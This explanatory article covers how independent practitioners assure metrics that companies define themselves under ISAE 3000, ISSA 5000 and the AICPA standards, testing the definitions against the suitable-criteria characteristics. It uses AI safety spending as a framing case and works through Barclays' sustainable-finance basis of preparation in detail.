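# Assuring company-defined metrics against a published basis of preparation, with AI safety spending as the test case

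## What it means to assure a number that a company has defined itself

Companies publish many figures that no law or accounting standard defines, and some hire an independent accountant or other professional to check them. One example is the share of a manufacturer's electricity that is "green". Suppose the manufacturer has two plants. The main plant uses 60 gigawatt-hours a year: 30 from wind, 15 from nuclear power and 15 from gas. The second plant uses 40 gigawatt-hours, all from coal. Even with accurate meters, the green share depends on whether nuclear power counts as green and whether the second plant is included.

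| What counts as green | Main plant only | Both plants |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 50% | 30% |
| Wind and nuclear | 75% | 45% |

The arithmetic behind all four percentages is right. If the company announces that 75% of its electricity is green, an outsider cannot check the claim until the company has written down what it means by green and which sites it includes. The outsider can then test whether the company's own rules produce 75%, which is a narrower check than the announcement suggests.

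### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants call such a check an assurance engagement, and the person or firm that carries it out the practitioner. The general international standard for this work is ISAE 3000 (Revised), written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Every engagement has at least three parties, according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' national edition of the standard, *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2015): the company responsible for the thing measured, the practitioner, and the intended users, who are the people or organisations the practitioner expects to use the report. For the manufacturer, an intended user might be a bank that lends at lower rates to companies with a high green share.

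The company usually runs the plants, works out the percentage, and chooses and pays the practitioner. When the company has invented the metric, it also writes the rules. The ethics code that binds practitioners addresses part of this problem by covering fees, financial interests in the client and long association with the client, all of which can compromise a practitioner's independence. But the code doesn't limit the company's control over the definition.

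The engagement has three more parts. The criteria are the benchmarks for measuring the subject. In this example, they are the definition of green, the list of sites and the rules for presenting the result. The evidence is whatever the practitioner gathers to test the figure against those criteria, such as electricity bills, meter logs, the contract with the wind farm, a confirmation from the supplier and a recalculation of the percentage. This evidence is ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive", in the words of the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, and the practitioner has to judge whether there is enough of it and whether it is good enough. The last part is the conclusion, which the practitioner must put in a written report.

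A misstatement is a difference between the reported figure and the figure that the criteria require. It can be deliberate or accidental, and it can be an omission. Whether a number is misstated therefore depends on the company's definition. If the manufacturer's rules count only wind and include both plants, a reported 75% overstates the correct figure by 45 percentage points. If the rules count nuclear power and leave out the second plant, 75% is correct.

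Practitioners look for material misstatements, those that could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the intended users, rather than for every discrepancy. Reporting 75.2% when the correct figure is 75.0% would make no difference to most readers, but it would matter to a bank that offers a lower interest rate starting at 75.1%.

There are two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the practitioner does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and then gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a greater risk of being wrong, and reports only whether anything they found suggests a material misstatement.

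The work behind limited assurance must be likely to raise users' confidence by a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2025), the IAASB's newer standard for sustainability information, places limited assurance anywhere from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports can therefore rest on very different amounts of work. Even in a limited assurance engagement, a practitioner who finds signs of a material misstatement must keep investigating until the doubt is resolved.

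Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so a company cannot make up for a poorly defined metric by asking for the lower level.

### Who wrote the criteria

For many metrics, the company does not have to invent a definition. A law may define the metric, or a recognised standard-setter may have issued a definition after a transparent public process. These are called established criteria, and the practitioner may presume they are suitable if they are relevant to what the intended users need to know and nothing indicates otherwise.

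Entity-developed criteria, which the reporting company writes for itself, are not presumed to be suitable. The practitioner has to examine them on their merits, and may need to consider how much room the company's managers had to choose a flattering definition. Criteria developed by an industry group that worked in private, or by a firm that sells its method, are not presumed suitable either, so a company gains nothing automatically by borrowing a definition from its trade association.

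Two companies' definitions of the same metric can differ without either being bad. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants for England and Wales, uses customer satisfaction as an example. One company might count the complaints it resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases in the three months after a first sale. Both measure something real, and a company could do well on one and badly on the other.

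An official source does not guarantee a usable definition, either. ICAEW suggests that practitioners ask whether two materially different versions of the same information could both count as "properly prepared" under the law or regulation. If so, the wording is probably too vague to serve as criteria on its own, and the company's management needs to write a basis of preparation. A statute that only required manufacturers to report their "green electricity" would fail this test, because the same manufacturer could report either 30% or 75% and comply.

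A basis of preparation is the document in which a company states how it defines, measures and presents its metrics. It may fill gaps in a law, or supply the whole definition where no law or standard exists. Either way, the intended users must have access to it. Without it, a reader who sees 75% cannot tell which cell of the table above the figure came from, and an assurance report does not help until the reader knows what the practitioner checked the figure against.

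### The standards and what each one covers

ISAE 3000 (Revised), the general-purpose standard, applies to assurance reports dated on or after 15 December 2015. It covers almost any subject, from the controls in a computer system to compliance with a code of conduct, but excludes audits and reviews of historical financial information, for which the IAASB has separate standards. Historical financial information is information in financial terms about a particular entity's past, drawn primarily from that entity's accounting system.

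The IAASB issued ISSA 5000 in November 2024 for assurance of sustainability information (environmental, social, governance and similar matters). The standard applies to information for reporting periods that start on or after 15 December 2026, and to figures that describe the position on a single later date. Practitioners may adopt it earlier. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, 2027 is the first full year covered. A practitioner who uses ISSA 5000 does not also have to apply ISAE 3000 (Revised), which remains in use for other subjects. The IAASB fact sheet *Sustainability Assurance ISSA 5000* adds that engineers, environmental consultants and other non-accountants may use the new standard if they have the competence and meet its ethical and quality-management requirements, or equally demanding ones.

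In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issues its own attestation standards. AT-C 105 applies to every engagement. The practitioner adds AT-C 205 for an examination, the American name for a reasonable assurance engagement, or AT-C 210 for a review, which gives limited assurance. The AICPA rewrote all three for reports dated from 1 May 2017, and the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* reported at the time that they grew out of ISAE 3000 (Revised).

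The American attestation standards do not yet have a section specifically on sustainability information. In February 2026 the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed two, one for examinations and one for reviews, drawing on ISSA 5000 and the AICPA's existing guide to the subject. If the board adopts them, they will apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*.

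### How common the practice is

Most large companies encounter this kind of assurance in sustainability reporting. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and two other professional bodies reviewed the 2024 reports of about 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions. IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026) reports that 75% obtained assurance on at least some of their sustainability disclosures, up from 73% a year earlier. The share was 51% in 2019, according to *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* (Morrison, 2026), which summarizes the same study. IFAC gives the 75% as a share of all companies surveyed, while Morrison gives it as a share of those that reported sustainability information. The two readings differ by only about two points because 97% of the companies reported such information.

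Limited assurance, the lower level, made up 83% of these engagements worldwide. In the United States, 88% of the large companies in the sample obtained some assurance, and 99% of the reports gave only limited assurance.

These percentages are a poor measure of how much of a company's reporting anyone has checked. In the survey's 2019–2021 edition, according to IFAC's *Deep Dive Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2023), a company counted as having obtained assurance even if the practitioner had looked at only one greenhouse gas number. The percentages also don't show how often the company had defined the metric itself, since many sustainability reports follow established criteria, at least in part. EFRAG (2026), the body that drafts the European Union's sustainability reporting standards, based its latest study on 905 assured statements for 2025, all prepared under those standards. The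 survey figures do show that large companies and practitioners are used to assurance outside the financial statements, so a company that wanted a check on a figure it had defined itself would not be asking for an unusual service.

### Where a figure for AI safety spending would fit

Safety spending is the money or computing power that an AI developer says it devotes to making its systems safe. The standard that would govern assurance of such a figure depends first on whether the figure counts as sustainability information, and the developer has considerable influence over that. Under ISSA 5000, sustainability matters include those described by a law or reporting framework and those "determined by the entity" for its sustainability reporting. The standard's examples of social topics include customer health and safety, so a developer could include safety spending without broadening the category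 much.

American practice has similarly depended on how a company presents the information. The 2018 edition of the guide containing the AICPA's *Introduction to Sustainability Examination and Review Engagements* applies when a company presents information as sustainability information, for example by putting it in a corporate social responsibility report or under a sustainability heading on its website. The guide would therefore cover a safety spending figure that a developer published in such a report. If the developer published the same figure in a blog post about its research, without such a label, the practitioner would probably use the general standards: ISAE 3000 (Revised) internationally, or AT-C 105 with AT-C 205 or 210 in the United States.

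If the figure is in dollars, it may also be unclear whether ISAE 3000 (Revised) applies. The standard excludes audits and reviews of historical financial information, and a dollar total taken straight from the developer's ledgers looks very much like that. Computing power measured in chip-hours is not excluded, because it is not in financial terms. A dollar figure that depends mainly on staff time records and on managers' judgements about which projects count as safety work is harder to classify. One could argue that the standard covers it because it does not come "primarily" from the accounting system, and the practitioner would have to decide this before accepting the job.

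The choice between ISAE 3000 (Revised) and ISSA 5000 matters less for the definition of a metric than one might expect. Both offer the same two levels of assurance, and both require criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A developer's definition would have to meet that test whether the figure appeared in a sustainability report or on a research page.

The harder problem is that no standard defines AI safety spending, so there are no established criteria to apply. The doubtful items are also large. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more faithfully may be making it both safer and a better product. The same goes for the filters that block dangerous requests and the computing power that a developer uses to test a model before release. Including or excluding such items could change the total as much as nuclear power and the second plant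 changed the manufacturer's green share. The developer would have to supply the definition, and it has an interest in reporting a large number. Could an independent practitioner still accept that definition as criteria?

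## The test a company-written definition must pass

A practitioner can accept a company's own definition as criteria only after testing it, and must do so before agreeing to the work. For this test, they rely on what they already know about the company and on discussions with its managers. They examine the definition again, in more depth, once the engagement has begun.

ISSA 5000 lists the steps a practitioner takes before accepting an engagement, and Australia's assurance standard-setter, the AUASB, has adopted them with small local changes. In the AUASB's version, the practitioner considers the company's processes and the subject it wants to measure, then the criteria, then whether evidence will be available, and finally whether the engagement has a rational purpose. If one of these preconditions is missing and the company can't fix this, the practitioner must normally decline the engagement.

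### Before the five characteristics

The subject must be something people can identify and measure consistently. The IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) gives greenhouse gases as an example. A company's emissions usually qualify, because accepted definitions and methods exist. Its effect on global temperature may not, however carefully the company defines it, because it is hard to separate one company's contribution from everyone else's or from the effects of deforestation.

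The company also needs a reasonable basis for its figure, which means a process and records good enough to produce it without material misstatement. A company still writing its criteria after the engagement has started may not have that basis, according to the IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2021), which covers sustainability and similar reports.

The practitioner then looks at where the criteria came from. Criteria that are neither established nor prescribed by law are not presumed suitable, and FRAS Canada's *Suitable criteria* gives Canadian practitioners the same rule. For a company-written definition, the IAASB suggests asking why the company needed its own, how it wrote the definition, and whether it worked out who would use the figure and what they needed to know. A company may produce a biased definition without intending to. If it has altered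 a recognised definition so that it differs from what others in the industry use, the practitioner should be alert to the possibility that managers made the change to improve the result.

All this takes more work than checking that a company has applied an official standard. On a complicated job, the practitioner may carry out some of the detailed procedures before accepting the engagement, though they would normally come after.

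A company's definition must have all five characteristics of suitable criteria defined in the AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. The practitioner decides how much weight each deserves in a particular engagement.

### Relevance

Criteria are relevant if the information they produce helps the intended users make decisions. A company's definition can be irrelevant because nobody at the company thought about who would read the figure. The practitioner may ask the company what kinds of decisions the users make and, if it has not considered this, ask it to do so.

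Whether criteria are suitable depends on who the report is for. A company that reports to shareholders on its workforce might cover only what the law requires, such as the gender pay gap. If it also reports to trade unions, they are likely to want training and safety incidents covered too, so criteria that suited the first report may not suit the second.

Relevance also depends on what the company discloses alongside the number. The IAASB gives the example of a retailer that surveys some of its customers to measure its reputation. Investors may not find the result useful if they can't tell how uncertain it is. The criteria could become relevant if they also required the retailer to disclose what percentage of its customers it surveyed.

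It also helps to know whether managers use the figure themselves. The AUASB suggests that if they don't, the practitioner may wonder why the company is reporting it, and whether the company chose it because it was easy to assure or made the company look good.

### Completeness

Criteria are complete if the information prepared under them includes all the factors that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions. Where relevant, complete criteria also include rules for presentation and disclosure.

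In a worked example from the IAASB's 2021 guidance, a company reports the green share of the energy it uses to make its own products. Its criteria may be complete if they cover, among other things, which facilities and products count, what "green energy" and "total energy" mean, how the company measures each, and how it presents the result. In the second year, the company extends the metric to the energy its major suppliers use to produce its raw materials. The old criteria are no longer complete because they don't define "major supplier" or the raw materials, or specify which of the suppliers' facilities to include.

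A definition can also be incomplete because the company has avoided an unwelcome subject. In another example from the guidance, a manufacturer of mobile phone networks asks for assurance on its whole sustainability report. Serious concerns have arisen about the health effects of its newest network, and the company has stopped production and lost major contracts. Masts are still operating near large cities while investigators look into their safety. The company's financial statements properly account for the financial consequences, but its sustainability report does not mention the matter. Criteria that allow this omission are unlikely to be complete, whoever wrote them.

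The manufacturer could ask for assurance on a few selected figures instead of the whole report, since the practitioner judges completeness only within the scope of the engagement. But the practitioner must also judge whether that scope is appropriate, as part of the rational purpose condition.

### Reliability

Criteria are reliable if different practitioners using them in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. Even criteria set by an official body can be unreliable, for example because their wording is ambiguous. In one of the IAASB's examples, a health regulator requires every hospital to report its performance each year, including its "never events", which are serious, preventable incidents such as surgery on the wrong patient. Because the regulator followed a transparent public process, a practitioner would ordinarily presume that its criteria were suitable.

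The definition of never events is ambiguous, however, and one of the metrics has several gaps. That metric is the percentage of patients in a follow-up programme who received an "appropriate care package" within seven days of discharge from inpatient care. The regulator has not defined "appropriate", "care package" or "inpatient care", or specified what event marks the discharge.

Even the seven-day period is unclear. Suppose a patient leaves hospital at 10 a.m. on 1 March and receives a package at 3 p.m. on 8 March. That is seven days later by the calendar, but 173 hours by the clock, five more than seven full days. One hospital could count this case as a success and another as a failure. The rules also don't settle which year's report should include a patient who goes home in late December and gets the package in January. The IAASB concludes that the criteria are not suitable as they stand.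 A company that wrote such a metric for itself would face the same objections and would have no presumption in its favour.

Reliable criteria do not have to produce an exact answer. The IAASB also describes a company that estimates its market share from its own sales, industry data and its main competitors' financial statements. The calculation involves assumptions and is unlikely ever to be completely precise. The practitioner may still conclude that the criteria are reliable if the method gives a fair indication of the company's share and is precise enough for users' purposes. The company would have to disclose the method, because it is part of the criteria. The board's 2025 guide reprints this example under the heading "Criteria that are not reliable", apparently by mistake, since the text still allows the practitioner to find them reliable.

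The precision a metric needs depends on how readers will use it. If a company estimates its market share at 20% and reasonable assumptions give anything from 18% to 22%, an investor can still tell that the company is a large competitor rather than a marginal one. The same estimate would be too rough to support a claim that the company had overtaken a rival with 19%.

### Neutrality

Neutral criteria produce information that is free from bias, to the degree appropriate in the circumstances. They normally cover both the favourable and unfavourable sides of a subject.

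The IAASB's example is an employee survey. Suppose the company's criteria let it publish only the questions that got the best answers. Every percentage may be accurate, but the criteria are not neutral. They may need to require the company to publish the less favourable answers too. They may also need to specify what the survey asks and how the questions are worded, since a survey that asks about colleagues but not about pay or workload is likely to produce favourable results.

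A company can also introduce bias through presentation, for example by choosing a graph scale that makes a steep fall look gentle. The criteria don't have to prescribe every axis, but they may need principles specific enough to prevent misleading presentation. A definition would also fail the test if the company rewrote it from year to year to remove bad results.

The IAASB compares suitable criteria to the rules of a game, which should be clear, complete and the same for everyone, and should not change arbitrarily. Unlike most players, a company that reports against its own criteria writes the rules itself, which is why the board tells practitioners to be particularly careful about the neutrality of such criteria.

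### Understandability

Understandable criteria produce information that the intended users can understand well enough to pick out the main points and judge whether those points matter to their decisions.

A company could fail this part of the test even if it calculated its number correctly. Suppose the manufacturer from the green electricity example replaced its published percentage with a "clean power index" of 150, where 100 represents its green share five years earlier. A bank could not tell whether the share had risen from 30% to 45% or from 2% to 3%. Scattering the relevant information over several reports and web pages can also make it hard to follow, even if each page is clear.

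Users may need a breakdown to make a decision, but too much detail can obscure the main point. The practitioner has to weigh relevance and completeness against understandability, and two competent practitioners could disagree about how much detail is appropriate.

### The American list

American practitioners use a shorter list of four attributes. The Journal of Accountancy names objectivity, measurability, completeness and relevance in its account of SSAE No. 10, an earlier AICPA attestation standard. The standard took effect for periods ending on or after 1 June 2001, according to *AT Section 101*, a text kept by the PCAOB, the US regulator of public-company auditors.

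Completeness and relevance are on both lists. Objectivity on the American list corresponds to neutrality, so the selective employee survey would fail that criterion. Measurability corresponds to reliability, so the hospital metric would fail that one. The American list has no separate entry for understandability, but this probably makes little difference in practice, because a figure that readers can't understand is unlikely to help them decide anything and so is unlikely to count as relevant. In both cases, practitioners are advised to decline the engagement if the criteria are unsuitable.

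### Definitions that mislead

Company-written criteria are also unsuitable if the information they produce would mislead the intended users. The IAASB calls this an overarching principle.

Suppose the manufacturer with two plants defines green electricity as wind or nuclear power, and limits the metric to its main plant. The definition is short and clear, and any two practitioners would calculate 75%. But if the company prints the figure under the heading "How we power our business", a bank could reasonably assume that it covers the second plant, which runs entirely on coal and uses 40% of the company's electricity. The company would need to include that plant, or at least make the limit obvious. Nuclear power is a harder case because some readers consider it green and others don't. A breakdown by source would let each reader decide.

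This principle overlaps with neutrality, since the IAASB also says that criteria are not neutral if they could mislead. Stating it separately makes it harder for a company to defend a definition by pointing to its clear wording. The practitioner also has to consider what readers will conclude from the result.

The company can find out by involving those readers. The IAASB considers company-written criteria more likely to be relevant when they come from a rigorous process with direct input from both the intended users and the people who oversee the company, such as its board. The users' input is the better protection against a flattering definition, because a board may improve the drafting but can share the managers' interest in a good number. If the users are a large and varied public, the company would also have to choose which of them to consult, which gives it some influence over the answer.

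### Leaving out confidential matters

A company may want its definition to let it withhold sensitive information. The practitioner has to test that exemption like any other part of the criteria.

The AUASB accepts omissions when a disclosure does not apply to the company or the law prevents it. It also accepts them when the company's reporting process is still immature, but the criteria should then require the company to disclose the omission and give the reason. In extremely rare circumstances, criteria may also allow a company to withhold confidential information, or information whose release would do more harm than good to the public interest. The AUASB's example is information that might prejudice an investigation into a suspected illegal act.

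A broad clause that let the company leave out anything "commercially sensitive" could make its definition unsuitable. The IAASB warns that criteria may not be relevant or complete enough if they permit a company to withhold information because it is confidential or could damage the company's reputation. A law or recognised framework that contains a narrow exemption may be presumed suitable, but that presumption does not extend to an exemption the company writes itself.

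If a company leaves out confidential information and its criteria don't permit the omission, the practitioner would ordinarily treat it as a misstatement and consider whether it is material. The company may sometimes be able to include a confidential amount in a total without itemising it, but only if users can make their decisions without the breakdown.

### Rational purpose

Even with a suitable definition, the practitioner must determine whether the engagement as a whole has a rational purpose. The engagement must be useful to the intended users and not mislead them, and its scope must be appropriate. For limited assurance, the practitioner must also expect to reach a meaningful level of assurance. If a law requires the engagement, the practitioner may presume that it has a rational purpose unless something indicates otherwise.

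The company has the most discretion over scope. If it publishes ten figures about its workforce and asks for assurance on only the two that improved, readers could think a practitioner had checked all ten, even if those two are very well defined. The AUASB gives this kind of selection, which covers good news and omits missed targets, as an example of a scope that may be inappropriate. Leaving out a significant site can also mislead readers.

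A narrow scope can also be legitimate. A company that has just begun to report may have good records for two of its ten figures and poor records for the rest. The practitioner can accept an engagement covering only those two, provided that it meets users' needs and users are unlikely to misunderstand what it covers. The practitioner may also consider whether the company mainly wants to attach the practitioner's name to the information inappropriately.

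In its *South African Assurance Engagements Practice Statement (SAAEPS) 1 Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2018), South Africa's audit regulator, the IRBA, recommends first deciding whether the engagement has a rational purpose. The practitioner asks why the company wants to exclude some of its information, who selected the criteria, and how much room for bias there is in applying them. The IRBA explains that the answers help the practitioner judge the subject and the criteria afterwards. An engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users selected the criteria or helped select them. The IRBA does not treat the order as strict, because a practitioner is unlikely to reach a conclusion about one precondition without considering the others.

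### How far a practitioner may help

When a company asks how to fix weaknesses in its definition, the practitioner can advise it, but ethical rules prohibit the practitioner from taking over management's responsibility for selecting or developing the criteria. The written terms of the engagement must also state that management has this responsibility.

People find it hard to judge their own work objectively, which accountants call a self-review threat. The IAASB's 2025 guide discusses how this can arise in a readiness assessment, a separate job in which the practitioner finds out whether the company could meet the preconditions and what it would have to change. The practitioner gives no assurance at that point and does not promise to accept the later engagement. But any suggestions they make about the criteria may threaten their independence in that engagement, so they would have to evaluate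 and address the threat before accepting it.

The practitioner may give advice if the company's managers make all the decisions that belong to them. The practitioner may also write down criteria that the company has developed but never documented. This doesn't create a self-review threat, because the practitioner is only recording what the company has told them.

In practice, pointing out a gap in a definition can be close to writing the rule that fills it. A practitioner might note that a headcount metric doesn't cover part-time staff, then recommend counting each of them as half an employee. That recommendation supplies a rule, which managers may adopt without much thought. Although the decision is formally management's, the practitioner will later have to decide whether the rule they proposed is suitable.

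### When the definition fails

If the practitioner finds a problem before accepting the work, they must discuss it with whoever is hiring them. The company can then revise the definition, or it may be able to drop the affected metric from the engagement. One unsuitable definition does not make the others unsuitable, but the remaining scope still has to make sense. If no change can meet the preconditions, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires them to, in which case their report cannot refer to ISSA 5000.

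An unclear definition fails the test for limited assurance as well as reasonable assurance, because gathering more evidence doesn't make the definition clearer. In the hospital example, a practitioner could read five thousand patient files and still not know what an appropriate care package was. The practitioner must also refuse to switch from reasonable to limited assurance partway through without a reasonable justification, and difficulty in obtaining enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not ordinarily one.

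Sometimes the practitioner discovers a problem with the criteria only after accepting the engagement. The company may have finished its criteria late, or applied different ones from those it described. The practitioner must then discuss the matter with the company and, if the criteria are unsuitable, consider withdrawing where the law allows. If they stay, the AUASB's version of the standard requires them to give a qualified conclusion, which makes an exception for the problem; give an adverse conclusion, which rejects the information as a whole; or decline to give a conclusion. The choice depends partly on how much of the information the problem affects.

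A practitioner's refusal to accept an engagement is much less visible. The practitioner must discuss it with the party that wanted to hire them, but the standard's rule on refusal does not require a public announcement. The company could still publish the figure without assurance, or take the same definition to another firm.

### The company pays the practitioner

The main objection to this arrangement is that the company pays the person who judges its definition. A practitioner who rejects the definition may lose the fee, and possibly other work from the company.

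Companies commonly pay for audits of their financial statements too, but a financial auditor checks the accounts against standards that someone else wrote. When a company defines its own metric, it both writes the rules and appoints the practitioner, so the assurance depends much more on the practitioner's willingness to object.

The standards address this mainly through duties on the practitioner and their firm. The firm must follow the ethics code and have a system for managing the quality of its work. Practitioners must judge the criteria by the users' needs, whatever the client prefers. They must also record their conclusions about the preconditions in enough detail for an experienced practitioner with no connection to the engagement to understand the important judgements. Some engagements require a further review of the team's significant judgements.

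These duties give a practitioner solid grounds for refusing a bad definition, and they leave a record that an inspector could examine. They do not remove the financial incentive, and much of the test depends on professional judgement, which leaves room for a practitioner to give a client the benefit of the doubt. The standards set out what practitioners should do but contain no data on how often that happens or how many definitions practitioners reject.

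Even a completely independent practitioner would solve only part of the problem, because the practitioner has to decide whether the company's definition is suitable, not whether it is the best one available. Suppose the manufacturer includes both plants and can reasonably argue either for counting nuclear power as green or for excluding it. It can then choose the definition that gives 45% over the one that gives 30%, and a practitioner could properly accept that choice.

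A user with bargaining power, such as a bank offering a cheaper loan for greener electricity, can negotiate the definition before it signs, and the bank has its own reasons to want a strict one. Members of the public who read the company's website have no comparable say. The IAASB encourages companies to involve their users and suggests that it may be desirable for users to acknowledge that the criteria suit their purposes. But it does not require users to agree before the metric can be assured.

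## What a published basis of preparation contains

Most readers have no say in how a company defines its metric, so they depend on the document that explains it. The assurance standards leave the layout of that document to the company. A useful test is whether an outsider could tell from the document if a single item, such as one loan, belongs in the total and at what amount.

Banks' totals for "sustainable finance" make good examples, because they add up money by purpose and no standard defines which purposes count. The British bank Barclays aims to facilitate $1 trillion of sustainable and transition finance from 2023 through 2030. It reported $94.4 billion for 2024, and $162.2 billion for 2023 and 2024 together. Both figures appear in KPMG's *Independent Practitioner’s Limited Assurance Report to Barclays PLC*, which the accounting firm signed on 12 February 2025.

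Barclays sets out the rules behind the figures in three documents. Its *ESG Reporting Framework*, written for the 2024 annual report, covers how the bank measures its main environmental, social and governance (ESG) metrics. Its *Sustainable Finance Framework* (2026) and *Transition Finance Framework* (2026) explain which deals qualify as sustainable and which as transition finance. Barclays issued these new versions of both frameworks in February 2026 and applies them to deals from 1 January 2026.

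### Name and purpose

Many readers will see only a metric's name and the number beside it. Barclays reports $94.4 billion of "Sustainable and Transition financing facilitated". The total includes bonds that Barclays helped clients sell to investors, who normally provide the money, as well as the bank's own loans. A careful reader might get a hint of this from the word "facilitated", but someone who took the whole figure for the bank's own lending would greatly overestimate it.

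A basis of preparation should also explain why the company produces the metric. Barclays classifies these deals to track progress towards its $1 trillion target. KPMG warns that the information may not suit any other purpose. An investor who wants to know how much of the bank's own money is tied up in wind farms, for example, needs a different figure.

### What the definition lets in

In the 2026 Barclays framework, sustainable finance "includes green, social, sustainability and sustainability-linked finance". That clause excludes very little. Most cases depend on the detailed criteria, which vary with what the client may do with the money.

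If the money has a dedicated purpose, Barclays checks that purpose against a list of eligible activities, some with stated exclusions. For instance, buying a building with an energy performance rating of A or B qualifies, unless the building is designed for extracting, storing, transporting or manufacturing fossil fuels. If only part of the money goes to eligible activities, Barclays counts only that part.

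If the client can spend the money on anything, Barclays looks at the client's business instead. The whole amount counts if more than 90% of the business is eligible, which Barclays may measure by revenue, assets or capital expenditure. Otherwise none of it counts, except for some special categories such as non-profit healthcare providers. The table applies these rules to four deals of $100 million each.

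| Deal | Amount counted |
|---|---|
| Dedicated purpose, with 70% of the money going to eligible activities | $70 million |
| General purpose, client earns 95% of its revenue from eligible activities | $100 million |
| General purpose, client earns 90% of its revenue from them and meets no other test | Nothing |
| General purpose, client earns 40% of its revenue from them but devotes 92% of its capital expenditure to them | $100 million |

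The 90% threshold is arbitrary but easy to apply consistently. The choice between three measures makes the rule looser, as the last row shows. There may be a good reason to allow that choice, since a power company replacing its coal plants with wind farms will spend on wind long before earning much from it. Still, a reader who knows only that the client "qualified" can't tell which measure Barclays used.

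Other clauses depend more on judgement. Barclays now counts some advice on mergers and acquisitions. A deal can qualify if the bank determines that the deal has a "robust strategic sustainability or transition rationale" and relates to a listed activity. A practitioner can check that Barclays recorded a rationale, but it is much harder to check whether the rationale is robust, and two practitioners could easily disagree.

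Readers may also object to a whole category. Sustainability-linked loans give the borrower an incentive to meet agreed targets, such as lower emissions, but the borrower need not spend the money on anything sustainable. Barclays reports them separately, at $12.0 billion for 2024. A reader who thinks they don't belong can therefore subtract them and get $82.4 billion. The other categories were $30.6 billion of environmental finance, $46.2 billion of social finance and $5.7 billion of transition finance. (The four add up to $94.5 billion, presumably because of rounding.)

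The transition category covers activities that help to reduce emissions, "directly or indirectly", in heavily polluting industries that are hard to clean up. Barclays says it "has developed its own" definition because there is no agreed one. Its list includes carbon capture and "blue" hydrogen, which producers make from natural gas while capturing some of the emissions. Many environmental groups would not count either, but they can see from the published list what they are objecting to. Because Barclays reports the category separately, they can also see that the disagreement could affect at most $5.7 billion out of $94.4 billion in 2024.

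A simple metric needs exclusions too. Barclays also reports how many people its charity partners placed into work (53,494 in 2024). Paid internships and seasonal jobs count, but unpaid internships and volunteering do not. Without that rule, one charity might count a month of unpaid work experience as a job and another might leave it out.

### Two banks, two definitions

HSBC, another British bank, reports a similar total. An earlier edition of its *Sustainable Finance and Investment Data Dictionary* starts from a very broad definition: "any form of financial service that integrates ESG criteria into business or investment decisions". HSBC then sets narrower conditions for what counts towards its target of providing or facilitating between $750 billion and $1 trillion by 2030.

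HSBC reports $102 billion for 2025 and $495.6 billion since 2020. Barclays had reached a cumulative $260.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to Euromoney's *Awards for Excellence national winners 2026* (2026), which implies about $98.5 billion for the year. The two annual figures can't be used to rank the banks, because HSBC's total covers investment as well as finance, and each bank decides for itself which clients and products qualify.

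### The boundary and the period

A basis of preparation must state which parts of the company the metric covers and for what period. Barclays' metrics generally cover the parent company and all its subsidiaries for calendar year 2024.

The bank's figures for operational emissions cover a different year, from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2024, and leave out two properties that it leased in September 2024. The AUASB accepts that a company may set different boundaries for different metrics, but a boundary the company chooses itself becomes part of the criteria that the practitioner tests.

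Assurance may cover only part of a metric, so the reader may need to consult the basis of preparation for what the figure includes and the assurance report for which part of it was checked.

A company that reports a total made up of deals must also decide when to check whether each deal qualifies. Barclays checks when the financing begins. Suppose a client qualifies in March because 92% of its revenue comes from renewable power, then buys a gas business in September. Under the 2024 rules, the March deal would have stayed in the total. The 2026 frameworks refer for the first time to removing deals that do not meet the criteria. This could make the total more accurate, but it also gives Barclays another judgement to explain.

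### The formula, the data and the estimates

Barclays uses a different formula for each type of product. For a bond, it normally divides the size of the deal by the number of bookrunners, the banks that manage the sale. If Barclays is one of four bookrunners on a $1 billion green bond, it counts $250 million, even if it found buyers for half of the bond. For a loan shared among several banks, it counts its own share.

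For its other lending, Barclays counts the credit limit at the start and any later increase when the client refinances. If a client arranges a $500 million credit line and draws only $50 million, Barclays counts the full $500 million. If the client later refinances and raises the limit to $600 million, Barclays adds another $100 million. The total therefore measures the credit Barclays made available, which can be far more than clients borrowed. That is a reasonable measure, but few people would guess it from the headline.

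The basis of preparation should also identify the source of the data. Barclays takes its loan data from its internal booking systems and its bond deals from Dealogic, a commercial database. It specifies that its 2024 list of bond deals matches the data it extracted on 8 January 2025. A provider can add or correct deals later, so without the date, a practitioner who downloaded the list in March might find differences and have to work out whether Barclays had made mistakes.

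When data are missing, the company has to estimate, and readers need to know its assumptions to judge whether the figure is precise enough. For example, a bond issuer may list several possible uses for the money without committing a fixed amount to each. Barclays then assumes an equal split. If its share of a bond is $100 million and four of the five listed uses are eligible, it counts $80 million, even though the issuer might spend most of the money on the fifth. An equal split is simple and leaves the company little room to choose a convenient figure.

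### Known limits

Companies often include a general warning about the quality of their data. Barclays cautions that reporting on non-financial metrics lacks the rigour and standard definitions of financial reporting. This is true of almost every such metric, so it doesn't help a reader decide how much to trust a particular one.

A specific limit is more useful than a general disclaimer. Barclays reports emissions from company vehicles only for the UK, because it has no expense data for other countries. A reader then knows what is missing and why, can guess that the true figure is higher, and can check in later years whether the gap has closed. Companies are less likely to volunteer a specific limit, because it points to something they haven't done.

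### Does assurance cover the definition or the sum?

KPMG checked Barclays' addition and also tested a selection of the deals in the total to see whether they met the bank's definition. A loan that Barclays had wrongly classified as green would have been a misstatement, even if the bank had recorded its amount correctly.
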